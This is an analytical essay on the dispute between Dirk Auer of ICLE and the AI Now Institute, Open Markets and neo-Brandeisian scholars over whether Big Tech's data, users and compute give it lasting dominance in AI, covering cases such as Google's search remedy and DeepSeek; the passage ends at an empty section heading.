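# Dirk Auer's dispute with the AI Now Institute and the neo-Brandeisians over Big Tech's power in AI

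## The two sides and what they mean by concentration

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, competition lawyers have argued over whether the companies that lead in search, social media, online retail and cloud computing will also come to dominate artificial intelligence. Dirk Auer, a competition-law scholar, thinks this fear lacks evidence. The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, two research and advocacy groups, think the takeover is already under way, as do legal scholars of the neo-Brandeisian school. That school, named after the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, treats concentrated private power as a harm in itself, to democracy, workers and small firms as well as to buyers. The two sides disagree about some of the facts, but much of their dispute is about what would count as a problem.

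### The people and their main texts

Auer directs competition policy at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research center in Portland, Oregon, that applies economics to legal questions. Informa Connect's *Dirk Auer*, a conference profile, also lists him as a professor at the University of Liège. He wrote much of his work on AI with Geoffrey Manne, ICLE's founder and president. Their skepticism about alarm over big technology firms predates ChatGPT. Manne and Auer (2021), in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia*, likened that alarm to dystopian fiction, which tends to exaggerate. Manne and Auer's *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024), their main paper on AI, came out that February and argues that the success of startups such as OpenAI undercuts the belief that large platforms can use their data to dominate new markets. They made related submissions to the European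 Commission in March 2024 (Manne and Auer (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*) and, with three colleagues, to the US Justice Department in July (Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*).

Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West lead the AI Now Institute, which was founded in 2017. Their April 2023 report, *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*, presented AI as an issue of power concentrating in Big Tech. That October, Myers West told an international meeting of competition authorities that no issue in AI policy mattered more than this concentration of power (*AI Now Managing Director Sarah Myers West Gives Remarks*, 2023). The institute returned to the theme at length in *Artificial Power* (June 2025).

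The Open Markets Institute, based in Washington and Brussels, works on monopoly across the economy. Lina Khan was its legal director before she became chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, in 2021. The institute's main texts on AI are *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) and a later policy roadmap with the Mozilla Corporation, *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*.

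The fullest legal argument on this side is in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2023 draft by law professors Tejas Narechania of Berkeley and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt. They thank Myers West for her suggestions and cite AI Now's 2023 report as one of the rare works on competition in AI.

### Who pays

ICLE takes corporate money. Truth on the Market, the blog where its scholars write, discloses past or current general support from Amazon, Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast, Intel, Verizon and others, but gives no amounts. It also discloses that Manne worked for Microsoft from 2006 to 2009, partly on antitrust. The AI Now Institute accepts no corporate donations and relies on foundation grants. Open Markets also refuses corporate sponsorship, although its *Funders and Supporters* (2021) lists several anonymous donors.

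Information on funding amounts is less complete. InfluenceWatch, a database run by the conservative Capital Research Center, found some of the amounts for ICLE in tax filings, and its *Open Markets Institute* lists two grants to that group. The donors themselves published other amounts in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* and Hewlett Foundation's *Open Markets* (2024).

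| Organization | Donors with known amounts | Other known donors |
|---|---|---|
| ICLE | Charles Koch Institute, $592,000 (2021); Sarah Scaife Foundation, $125,000 (2022); Computer and Communications Industry Association, $100,000 (2022) | Amazon, Facebook, Google and other companies |
| AI Now | Humanity AI, a pooled fund of ten foundations, $500,000 | Open Society Foundations, Ford Foundation, Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, Luminate |
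| Open Markets | Knight Foundation, $1 million or more over several years; an anonymous donor, $1 million or more; Hewlett Foundation, $300,000 (2024); Omidyar Network Fund, $200,000 (2019) and $150,000 (2021) | Open Society Foundations, Nathan Cummings Foundation and others, by size band |

The list of AI Now's other donors comes from InfluenceWatch and is current as of June 2024. Both sides have backers with a stake in the outcome. The Computer and Communications Industry Association is a trade group for technology companies. Omidyar gave its 2021 grant to Open Markets expressly for work on the harms of tech monopolies, and Mozilla, which co-published the group's roadmap, competes with Google and Microsoft in web browsers. ICLE's bloggers and AI Now each deny that money shapes their conclusions. Outsiders cannot check either denial, so they have to judge the arguments by their evidence.

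### Concentration, market power and barriers to entry

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market or an input. Antitrust agencies commonly measure it by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Market power, unlike concentration, is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, the competitive level without losing its customers. Suppose a village has two bakeries, each selling half the bread. The market scores 5,000 (50² + 50²) on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, well within the highly concentrated range. But if a loaf costs $2 to make and one baker raises the price from $2 to $3, customers will switch to the other, who has spare ovens. Neither baker has market power, provided that the two do not collude. If the second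 bakery closed, the first could probably charge $3.

Susan Athey, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, described an AI version of this case in an interview that Manne and colleagues quote. She said the industry may turn out very concentrated, but two or three good enough open models might still constrain the companies that sell access to theirs. She did not say how good those models would have to be. Some evidence suggests that concentration and market power do not always rise together. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), a paper on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that firms adopting non-generative AI did not gain significantly in market power, while concentration in AI innovation went together with higher concentration of sales.

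A barrier to entry keeps new firms out of a market even when incumbents perform poorly, but economists disagree about the exact definition. Joe Bain counted anything that lets established firms hold prices above the competitive level without attracting newcomers. George Stigler counted only costs that newcomers must bear and incumbents never did. A hugely expensive training run can be a barrier under Bain's definition, but it isn't one under Stigler's if the incumbents had to pay for theirs too.

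Manne and Auer argue, in the spirit of Stigler, that if data counts as a barrier because it makes a product better, then every improvement or price cut is also a barrier, and competition becomes the offense. Truth on the Market's *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) extends the point to capital: many industries need large upfront investments, and nobody regulates them as utilities for that reason alone. This is a good argument against punishing a firm for having data or money, but a much weaker one for the claim that newcomers can enter the market. An advantage that a company earned fairly can still keep rivals out, and that may matter more to a legislator deciding whether to write new rules than to a judge deciding whether anyone broke the existing ones.

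The two sides also define the market differently. ICLE argues that there is no single "AI market", only many products, some of which compete with software that uses no AI. A leader in general chatbots may lose in legal research, and one layer of the industry can be competitive while another is concentrated. Narechania and Sitaraman also divide the industry into layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications), but they look at ownership across layers as well as within them, because a cloud company that also sells models can favor its own. The AI Now Institute also counts financial backing. Its 2025 list of the main players describes OpenAI as "backed by Microsoft" and Anthropic as backed by Amazon and Google, and the institute concludes that the field has hardly opened up. To Auer, OpenAI is the newcomer that beat Google. Both descriptions were accurate, and which one matters depends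 on how much control the backers gain.

### Two standards

Under the consumer-welfare standard, which US courts have broadly followed since the late 1970s, a judge or regulator examines how conduct affects buyers through price, quality, output and innovation. The standard is broader than its critics sometimes suggest, since agencies applying it have often acted over lost innovation when prices had not changed, though the harm must eventually reach buyers.

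Neo-Brandeisians accept that harm to buyers matters, but they also consider other harms. Suppose three companies sell nearly all access to AI models, compete hard, and cut prices every year while quality rises. Under the consumer-welfare standard, there is little to object to. A neo-Brandeisian would still worry, for reasons that Narechania and Sitaraman set out. If most of what people read passes through three companies' models, the owners of those companies gain unusual influence over public debate. The companies' profits pay for lobbying on tax and labor law as well as on AI. Wealth gathers among a few executives and shareholders. A failure at one supplier can take down hospitals, banks and government offices that depend on it. Cheaper access does not solve these problems, and may make them worse by increasing dependence on these companies.

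AI Now considers the usefulness of the product nearly irrelevant. It argues that the public should ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, tied to Microsoft's, is good for society. Open Markets Institute similarly describes its mission as protecting the political economy from concentrations of private power.

The usual objection to a standard with so many aims is that it gives a regulator no way to choose among them. For example, it wouldn't tell a regulator whether having more rivals was worth it if splitting up the three companies raised prices by a fifth. Manne and Auer warn against making firms hold back from competing in order to have more firms "simply for its own sake". The critics can fairly answer that democracies trade unlike things against each other all the time, usually in legislatures, which is one reason the critics prefer legislation to lawsuits. But they still need to say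 how much buyers should pay for dispersed power. The dispute is only partly about values, because Narechania and Sitaraman also predict high prices, poor service and less innovation, and the two sides can check those predictions against the same evidence.

### Whether to act early

Auer bases his case for restraint on error costs. He weighs the harm done by wrongly intervening against the harm done by wrongly holding back.

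1. AI markets are new and changing fast, and regulators do not yet know where one market ends and another begins.
2. The main theories behind early action, such as data network effects (more users yield more data, which improves the product and draws more users), have little empirical support.
3. Large platforms may be the strongest challengers to today's AI leaders, so blocking their products or partnerships could remove competition.
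4. Remedies can misfire even where a real problem exists. Forced data sharing, for one, may sometimes dampen competition.
5. Early intervention is therefore likely to do more harm than good.

The European Commission recently ordered Google to share search data with rivals and open Android to competing AI assistants. In ICLE's *Dirk Auer Quoted in Brussels Signal*, Auer made the testable prediction that Europeans would end up with fewer assistants as a result, because a company may withhold a feature rather than give rivals deep access to its system.

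The critics start from the internet platforms of the 2000s.

1. Regulators left those platforms alone while they were young, and a few firms became entrenched.
2. AI products change quickly, but the structure beneath them, with its few suppliers of chips and cloud computing, is stable enough to regulate now.
3. Entrenchment is hard to undo, because customers are locked in and the companies have acquired political influence.
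4. Antitrust suits come after the damage, one defendant at a time, and courts have made them hard to win.
5. Governments should therefore set rules in advance.

Brookings' *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence* illustrates the first premise with the platforms' history of championing open access while they were growing and closing their systems once they dominated. For the third, Narechania and Sitaraman draw on the "Collingridge dilemma". Early on, regulators know too little about a technology to control it, and by the time they know enough, its makers are too powerful. For the fourth, they cite two legal rules. A plaintiff who accuses a company of selling below cost to drive out rivals must show that it could later recoup the losses. And a company with no legal duty to supply its competitors may charge them a high wholesale price while selling cheaply at retail itself. The search case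 against Google supports at least the complaint about speed, since the Justice Department sued in 2020 and the court ruled in August 2024, but it also shows that the government can win.

People who agree on the odds that AI markets will become entrenched can still disagree about whether to intervene early if they differ on how much of the harm later enforcement could repair. Let *p* be the chance of entrenchment if nobody acts, *C* the cost of intervening when there was no need, and *L* the part of the harm from entrenchment that later enforcement could not repair. If early action works when it is needed, it is worthwhile whenever *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, that is, when *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *L*). If *C* is 100 and *L* is 300, *p* has to exceed 25 percent. If later enforcement could repair most of the harm, so that *L* falls to 25, *p* has to exceed 80 percent.

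Each side thinks the other assumes what it should prove. Manne and Auer doubt the lesson of the 2000s, arguing that if the platforms were so entrenched, a little-known company should not have beaten them to the first hugely popular chatbot. One of Auer's co-authors returned to the point in Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, writing that after several years of investigations, durable market power and demonstrable harm "remain elusive". The critics answer that regulators who wait for demonstrable harm will always be too late to stop entrenchment. I don't find either reply decisive, and both sides make concessions that weaken their bolder claims. Manne and Auer concede that the platforms' existing services could become an advantage once AI companies have to make money at scale. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that common ownership of chips and cloud services may bring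 real benefits, and they would not separate the two for now.

### What each side wants done

ICLE mostly favors restraint. It wants agencies to apply existing competition law case by case, define markets carefully and demand evidence of harm, while leaving large platforms free to launch AI products and form partnerships with startups.

Narechania and Sitaraman would borrow from railroad and utility law: bans on one company owning certain layers together, duties to serve all customers on equal terms, requirements that systems work with one another, and licensing. They also propose public alternatives, such as government-owned computing capacity. Open Markets would treat cloud computing as a public utility, separate it from the largest platforms, and block or unwind those platforms' AI mergers and partnerships. Open Markets and Mozilla also urge easier switching between providers and stronger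 digital-competition laws that bind companies before any abuse is proved.

The AI Now Institute supports much of this, but while Open Markets and Mozilla want many companies building AI, AI Now rejects the industry's present course toward ever larger systems. It would still object if twenty competing firms were on that course. Its 2025 road map calls for worker organizing, local campaigns over data centers, a "zero-trust" policy agenda and innovation "without AI at the center".

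### How far they have answered each other

The two sides have mostly addressed the same officials in separate submissions, rather than each other. In their February 2024 paper, Manne and Auer mainly criticize regulators. They quote Khan's remark that "we are still reeling from the concentration that resulted from Web 2.0", and in a footnote they cite a *Politico* article by Sitaraman and Narechania, though not the pair's longer academic paper. The argument itself names neither AI Now nor Open Markets, where Khan once worked. Narechania and Sitaraman direct their criticism of "permissionless innovation" at Adam Thierer, another advocate of light regulation. No direct reply to Auer from AI Now or Open Markets has come to light, though one may exist.

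## Whether Big Tech's data and users give it an advantage in AI

Google, Meta and Microsoft hold enormous records of what people search for, watch, write and click on. The critics argue that these records, and the users who keep adding to them, give the companies a lead in AI that newcomers cannot close. This is the loop of data network effects, and getting from it to dominance in AI takes four premises:

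1. More data makes a better product.
2. The gain does not level off before rivals are left behind.
3. Data from search or social media is useful for AI.
4. Rivals cannot obtain substitutes.

### The critics' evidence

Most of the evidence is in *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026), a working paper by Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute. For the first premise, Radsch describes how companies use data from their users to improve their systems. Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 services, so it can learn from searches, clicks and prompts in one service and improve another. Independent research on search engines also supports the premise. Schaefer and colleagues found in 2018 that search results improve as an engine gathers more data on earlier searches, as the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright note in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive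 advantage* (2020).

Radsch offers less support for the second premise. She acknowledges that economists still dispute whether data advantages last. She argues that dominance is more likely when a product learns both from its users as a group and from each user individually. An AI assistant that improves with everyone's corrections and also remembers each person's habits would fit that description. She adds that some data has to be fresh, so a rival that copied Reddit's discussions last year would still need this year's.

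The third premise has the most direct support, because the companies have used the data. Meta trained models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, Microsoft drew on LinkedIn, Bing and the code-hosting site GitHub, and Google used YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of video every minute. This shows that the companies thought the data was useful, but not how much it improved their models.

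On substitutes, Radsch points out that Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos violates its terms of service. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of web traffic, now blocks AI crawlers by default. But many website owners let Google's crawler in because they fear disappearing from its search results, so Google may keep reading pages that block its rivals. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute similarly warns against treating data as a "naturally occurring resource". Companies create it through their own products, and a company without such products has to get it from someone else.

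Radsch concedes that exclusive deals between content owners and AI developers are extraordinarily rare, and that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as they remain rare. Reddit, for instance, sold access to both Google and OpenAI. But she argues that other terms can have an effect similar to exclusivity, such as cloud credits that tie a publisher to one company's services. That is plausible, but most of these contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often it happens.

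### Manne and Auer's reply

In *From Data Myths to Data Reality*, Manne and Auer mainly criticize the second and fourth premises. They argue that a company needs enough data, which is much easier to achieve than having the most. They cite a 2019 review by the economist Catherine Tucker, who found little evidence of economies of scale in digital data, and their own 2021 survey of the research. Both reviews predate ChatGPT. Still, Manne and Auer are right that officials have sometimes relied on very little evidence. The Furman Report, a 2019 review for the British government, cited two empirical studies on incumbents' data advantages. The studies contradicted each other, but the report still concluded that data might give incumbents an "unmatchable advantage".

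Manne and Auer point to two substitutes for Big Tech's data. One is public datasets, which OpenAI largely relied on to improve its models' mathematical reasoning. The other is synthetic data, and they cite work at MIT in which models trained on synthetic images outperformed models trained on real ones. Radsch considers synthetic data a weak substitute, because a model must learn from a great deal of real data before it can generate good examples. But a newcomer doesn't have to build that first model. The AI Now Institute itself reports that the Chinese startup DeepSeek is widely believed to have trained its model partly on the outputs of OpenAI's. If so, DeepSeek got some of the benefit of OpenAI's data without having it.

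Manne and Auer also think engineering matters more than the amount of data. A developer can often do better with a small, carefully chosen set of images than with a huge, messy one. Google overtook Yahoo despite starting with far fewer users, TikTok grew despite competition from Instagram, and Uber had no customer data when it began competing with cab companies. These examples show that companies can overcome a data disadvantage, but not how often they do, because a list of successful challengers leaves out the startups that failed for lack of data.

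Their conceptual objection is that calling better products a barrier treats competition itself as one. That objection has less force when a company did not win its data by competing fairly. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search and had used anticompetitive contracts to secure its place as the default search engine. Google presumably gained some of the searches it learned from through those contracts.

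Manne and Auer's main example was ChatGPT. In February 2024, they estimated its market share at about 60 percent, while warning that reliable numbers were hard to find. In April 2023, it had 206.7 million unique visitors, against 19.5 million for Google's chatbot, Bard. Midjourney, OpenAI's Dall-E and Stable Diffusion led in image generation, although Google and Meta had vast collections of pictures. Manne and Auer added that the market was "in flux" and that they could not tell whether the startups' success would last. Bard's growth of 187 percent in May, reported in the headline of their source for the April figures, was a possible sign of change. In November 2024, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) repeated the argument to Japan's competition authority in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, but softened one claim. They now described the tech giants as "largely unable",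 rather than "unable", to use their data to outcompete startups.

### What diminishing returns do and don't settle

Both sides can accept that returns to data diminish and still disagree about the second premise. Suppose a product's error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.1, an exponent invented for this example. Ten times as much data would then cut the error rate by about 21 percent, since 10^−0.1 is about 0.79.

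| Training examples | Error rate | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.0% | |
| 10 million | 7.9% | 2.1 points |
| 100 million | 6.3% | 1.6 points |
| 1 billion | 5.0% | 1.3 points |

Auer could point out that the last 900 million examples help less than the first 9 million did. A rival with a tenth of the leader's data can also catch up through any engineering improvement that cuts its errors by 21 percent.

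The critics could answer that the curve never goes flat. A company with ten times its rival's data makes 21 percent fewer errors however large both become, and if users choose the better product, it could win nearly all of them. A rival would need 1,024 times (2^10) as much data to halve its error rate without better methods. It could close the gap with better engineering, but only until the leader copied it. On these assumptions, the outcome depends on whether methods spread between companies faster than data does.

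### Hagiu and Wright's model

Hagiu and Wright studied what happens when two such companies compete. In their model, an incumbent and an entrant set prices over endless periods, and in each period all customers buy from whichever firm offers the better deal. In the basic version, a product is worth

*s* + *f*(*N*)

to a customer, where *s* is its value before the firm has learned anything from customers, *N* is the number of periods the firm has won so far, and *f* is the value that learning adds. This added value rises with *N* until the firm has learned all it can. Winning customers today therefore makes the product better tomorrow, and a firm may sell below cost to get them.

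Suppose both firms have learned all they can, and the incumbent's product is worth $15 to each customer and the entrant's $14. If their costs are equal, the incumbent wins every period and earns $1 per customer. Earlier, the entrant might have won despite having less data if it had more to gain from learning, because it would have accepted bigger losses to attract customers.

The basic version gives Auer a strong argument. The firm that keeps winning is also the one that creates the most value overall, so a lasting lead doesn't prove that the market has failed. But that value includes the firm's profits. *Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) explains that a leader that pulls away can keep more of the value for itself, and customers may end up worse off.

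The result can also fail when a product learns both from all users and from each user separately. Customers are then reluctant to leave a product that has adapted to them, and they want the product that everyone else will use. If they all expect the others to stay with the incumbent, they may all stay, even though they would be better off moving to the entrant together. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from such an effect in search, although users can easily switch to Bing. They consider data network effects weaker than ordinary ones, such as those of a social network, because a challenger can buy data or write better algorithms more easily than it can get a user's friends to join.

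In the final version of their article, Hagiu and Wright (2023) use their model to show that forced data sharing helps consumers when one firm is far ahead, because it makes the laggard a stronger competitor, but hurts them when the firms are closely matched. A firm that expects to receive its rival's data anyway has less reason to win customers with low prices. Manne and Auer mention in their main text only that sharing may dampen competition, and put the finding that it can help consumers in a footnote.

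The third premise lies outside the model. Manne and Auer read the model as implicitly covering data that a company carries from one market into another, but Hagiu and Wright say in the 2020 version that they do not consider this issue. In 2021 they suggested that old data is often much less useful in new applications than people assume, but this was a judgment rather than a result, and they made it before ChatGPT was released.

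### The record by late 2026

Manne and Auer were wise to add their caveat. According to ICLE's early 2026 white paper *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86 percent in the year to March 2025 to roughly 65 percent in January 2026, as Gemini, the successor to Bard, gained on it. By late 2026 Google was again one of the top three developers, with Anthropic and OpenAI. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, found in July 2026 that these three held more than 84 percent of the market for AI agents.

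Google's recovery shows that an early lead over an incumbent can shrink quickly. It is weaker evidence about whether data gives Big Tech an advantage, because Google also had money, chips, researchers and a way to offer Gemini to billions of people.

Meta is a clearer test of whether user data gives an advantage. It too is rich, and few companies have more data on how people talk to each other. Yet ICLE puts its assistant's share of the chatbot market at about 0.2 percent for the year to March 2025 and below 1 percent in January 2026. These figures may understate Meta's reach, since a measure of chatbot traffic can miss people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. Still, Anthropic, which has neither a search engine nor a social network, is one of the three leaders in the French authority's count. If a large store of user data were enough to win the market, Meta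 should not be this far behind a company that started without one.

The critics can still defend a narrower claim. The AI Now Institute expects Meta's data to benefit the company mainly in advertising, where it can use AI to link the photos and videos people post to things they might buy. Meta's small share of chatbot use is little evidence either way about that.

### Who owns the route to users

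AI Now's second argument rests on Big Tech's access to users and doesn't depend on its data. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model comparable to OpenAI's latest, at a fraction of the computing cost. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, lost nearly 17 percent of its market value in a day, while shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. AI Now found this unsurprising, because if many companies can supply a good model cheaply, the advantage shifts to whoever owns the search engine, phone or office software through which people will use it. One day of share prices is weak evidence, but Auer can't easily dismiss the reasoning, because it gets stronger if he is right that newcomers can build good models without Big Tech's data.

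This is an argument about leveraging, which means using a strong position in one market to gain an advantage in another. Google is the obvious example. Radsch says that by the end of 2025, more than 60 percent of Google searches included an AI-written overview by default. Google has also built Gemini into Gmail, its office software and Android, the operating system it supplies to phone makers. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base its own models, including those behind a new version of Siri, on Gemini.

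ICLE responds by citing Meta again, which put its assistant in WhatsApp's search bar, where users cannot remove it. The assistant's share still stayed tiny, while ChatGPT became the leader without a phone or search engine of its own. The white paper therefore opposes any general presumption against such integration. If the share figures are roughly right, good placement can't make a product succeed when people don't much want it.

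A company may also gain an advantage by shutting rivals out of its platform. In October 2025, Meta changed its terms to keep general-purpose AI assistants off WhatsApp's service for businesses. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December, and the European Commission and Brazil opened their own inquiries. ChatGPT has other ways to reach people, but smaller assistants such as Luzia and Zapia have no channels of their own. For them, the change could amount to foreclosure, which means being denied a route to customers that they need to compete.

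### The Google search remedy

Judge Mehta's September 2025 remedy in the search case bars Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, its Chrome browser, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*. Google must also give rivals some of its search index and data on how users interact with results, and supply them with search results and ads. Rivals may show the results that Google supplies but may not train language models on them, according to *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn.

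Mehta turned down requests to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying to be the default. He also refused to bar Google from favoring Gemini within Chrome, writing that he would "not hobble Google's competitiveness" when its rivals promote their own AI products in the same way. His reasoning is close to Auer's view that large platforms may be the strongest challengers to today's AI leaders.

Google's own position on data supports the critics. The JOLT Digest, a Harvard law and technology publication, reports that when Google appealed in January 2026 against a court order to share search data, it warned that sharing the data would have devastating effects on its ability to compete in AI. Google had good reason to exaggerate, but its warning is hard to reconcile with the idea that search data gives it little advantage in AI.

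Hagiu and Wright's result doesn't show clearly whether the order is a good idea. Google is far ahead in search, where their model supports sharing, but much closer to its rivals in AI assistants, where sharing might weaken competition. The order affects both markets, and a model of one market can't be used to compare the two effects.

There is also little experience to draw on. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February 2026, as Bloomberg's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. In May, Mehta refused to suspend the data-sharing requirement during Google's appeal, partly because he expected the transfers to take a while anyway, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). As of August, the appeals were still pending.

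The anti-monopoly group Economic Liberties states its view of the case in the title of *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened*. ICLE takes the same rise as a sign of healthy competition. Market shares alone cannot show which view is right, because Gemini became a better model while Google was putting it in front of more people.

### Access to Android

Europe's rules on Android could help separate those two causes. They rest on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which places fixed duties on large platforms without first requiring proof of abuse. Early in 2026 the European Commission opened a proceeding to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services access to Android features comparable to that of its own services. If rival assistants then gain users on Android in Europe but not elsewhere, Gemini's privileged access probably mattered. If little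 changes, Gemini's popularity probably owes more to quality, or to defaults that the rules leave alone. A third possible outcome is the one Auer predicts, that Europeans will end up with fewer assistants, which would weaken the critics' case.

ICLE also complains that the DMA covers Gemini when Google builds it into Android but may not cover a standalone assistant such as ChatGPT, however large it becomes. The criticism is fair, since legislators wrote the law before such products mattered, but it could equally support extending the law to OpenAI. A second ICLE white paper, *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, warns that the act may soon be out of date but accepts that the concerns about entrenched platforms that led to it "remain important".

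## Whether the cost of compute keeps rivals out

A newcomer that has found enough data still needs compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models. DeepSeek's cheap model of January 2025 persuaded many people that compute was no longer a major obstacle. But they drew three conclusions from it: that a company can build a good model cheaply, that it can build the best model cheaply, and that it can serve many users without buying from Big Tech. The evidence is fairly strong for the first conclusion, weak for the second, and sparse for the third.

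### Why one model might cost less than two

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water is a common example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay a second set of pipes. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, one firm is cheaper when

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

however the two firms would divide the output between them.

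Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the most capable AI models come close to being natural monopolies. A developer has to pay for compute, data and researchers before anyone uses its model. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, cost an estimated $100 million or more. Each answer after that costs very little, so the average cost falls as more people use the model, and a newcomer with few users can't match that cost. Vipra and Korinek expected one company or a handful to lead in the most capable models, with intense competition among weaker ones.

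Suppose training a model costs $1 billion a year, serving each user costs $10 a year, and 100 million people want the service. These numbers and the prices in the table are invented.

| | One company | Two companies with 50 million users each |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Serving users | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Total cost | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Price per user | $50 | $32 |
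| Users' total bill | $5 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Profit | $3 billion | $0.2 billion |

The second company spends $1 billion on a model that does the same job as the first company's, yet users pay $1.8 billion less. Vipra and Korinek note in a footnote that a single producer would be the most efficient but would gain market power. If a regulator held the single company's price to $20, users would pay only $2 billion, which helps explain why the critics like utility regulation. But the regulator would have to know the company's real costs, and a company that can never earn more than its costs has little reason to build something better.

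Competition between the two companies may not last either. Once both have paid for training, each can gain by undercutting the other as long as its price stays above $10. At $15 they would together lose $1.5 billion a year, and one would eventually give up. Low prices could therefore be followed by a monopoly.

### Whether AI fits the theory

A year later, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) described a very different market. They counted 14 companies with models better than the original GPT-4. The top two models, from OpenAI and Google, were so close that users would prefer OpenAI's answer only about 52 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 percent in under 18 months, and many observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running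 costs.

Korinek and Vipra still worried that the market would tip toward one or a few companies. Spending on compute for frontier models had been growing about threefold a year, and a market that grows more slowly than that can support fewer and fewer developers. If the industry's income after running costs could pay for ten frontier models today, and that income doubled every year while the cost of a model tripled, it would pay for about four models after two years (10 × (2/3)² ≈ 4.4) and two after four years. If income quadrupled every year instead, there would be room for more developers. Korinek and Vipra did not claim to know whether income or costs would grow faster. They also saw a risk that the company with the best model would use it to build the next one, extending its lead.

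Goldstein and Salib (2026) give the fullest reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a *Minnesota Law Review* essay directed mainly at Narechania and Sitaraman. Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training matters only in relation to the size of the market. On their rough figures, OpenAI may have spent $1 billion training GPT-5 and spends about $5 billion a year answering users, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. In a hypothetical market of a billion users instead of 100 million, costs would come to $11 per user with one company and $12 with two. The second company would add a dollar a year per user, which is a small price for having a choice.

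Goldstein and Salib's comparison with a ping-pong ball factory is a weaker part of their case. When the factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to add another as cheaply as the first. But a trained model has no such limit, because its owner can run copies on as many chips as it can get. The $1 billion figure is probably too low as well. They acknowledge that the leading developers lose money, and attribute most of the losses to research and growth. But a company that has to replace its model every few months can't stop doing research, so much of that spending is also a fixed cost of staying at the frontier.

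Goldstein and Salib also argue that followers can catch up cheaply, and their main example is DeepSeek. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $595 million in six months, $354 million in a year and $125 million in two years. That decline is steep, but not steep enough to support their claim that matching the best model six months late is cheap. Most of the saving would have to come from other sources, such as unusually good engineering or learning from the leader's model.

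### DeepSeek's $5 million

In late 2024 DeepSeek published a paper on V3, a model that outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. In January 2025 it released R1, which built on V3 and added step-by-step reasoning.

ICLE scholars took this as evidence of healthy competition. ICLE's *DeepSeek Shows There's No AI Monopoly*, which *City Journal* published in full, cited the $5 million and concluded that dominance was "more fragile than markets and regulators believed". It also answered Lina Khan, who had presented DeepSeek's success as a sign of the dangers of entrenched monopolies, by arguing that DeepSeek could not have succeeded if the monopolies were so entrenched. Brian Albrecht, ICLE's chief economist, probably wrote the article, because his RealClearMarkets author page lists one from February 2025 with nearly the same title. Lazar Radic, another ICLE scholar, wrote ICLE's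 *DeepSeek Shows Why Regulators May Be Getting AI Wrong*, according to Goldberg's *How AI regulations can harm innovation*. Both articles are close to Auer's position, but he does not appear to have written either.

The $5 million covered the compute for training V3, but not the research into how to train a model so cheaply or the other costs of running an AI company. ICLE's *3 policy lessons from the DeepSeek panic* conceded that the breakthrough seemed overstated and mentioned estimates of total spending above $1 billion. That total isn't the cost of V3 either, since a company can use the same chips and staff for many models.

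Goldstein and Salib accept that DeepSeek's figure leaves out research but say that this changes little. They argue that OpenAI's $100 million for GPT-4 leaves it out too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That is a good answer for companies that copy existing work, but a company that wants to lead has to pay for new research. V3 also came about 21 months after GPT-4. If costs halve every eight months, a model as good as GPT-4 should have cost about $16 million by then. DeepSeek's figure is roughly a third of that, which is impressive but much less so than the twentyfold drop from $100 million to $5 million suggests.

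The AI Now Institute set out its own reading in June 2025:

1. Advancing the frontier still takes enormous amounts of compute, and reasoning models also get better with scale.
2. DeepSeek probably learned from the outputs of OpenAI's o1 model.
3. Cheaper AI leads people to use more of it, so total demand for compute may rise.
4. Cloud owners gain either way. If compute is scarce, they control the supply, and if models become more efficient, they can sell more at lower cost.

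### How close the followers are

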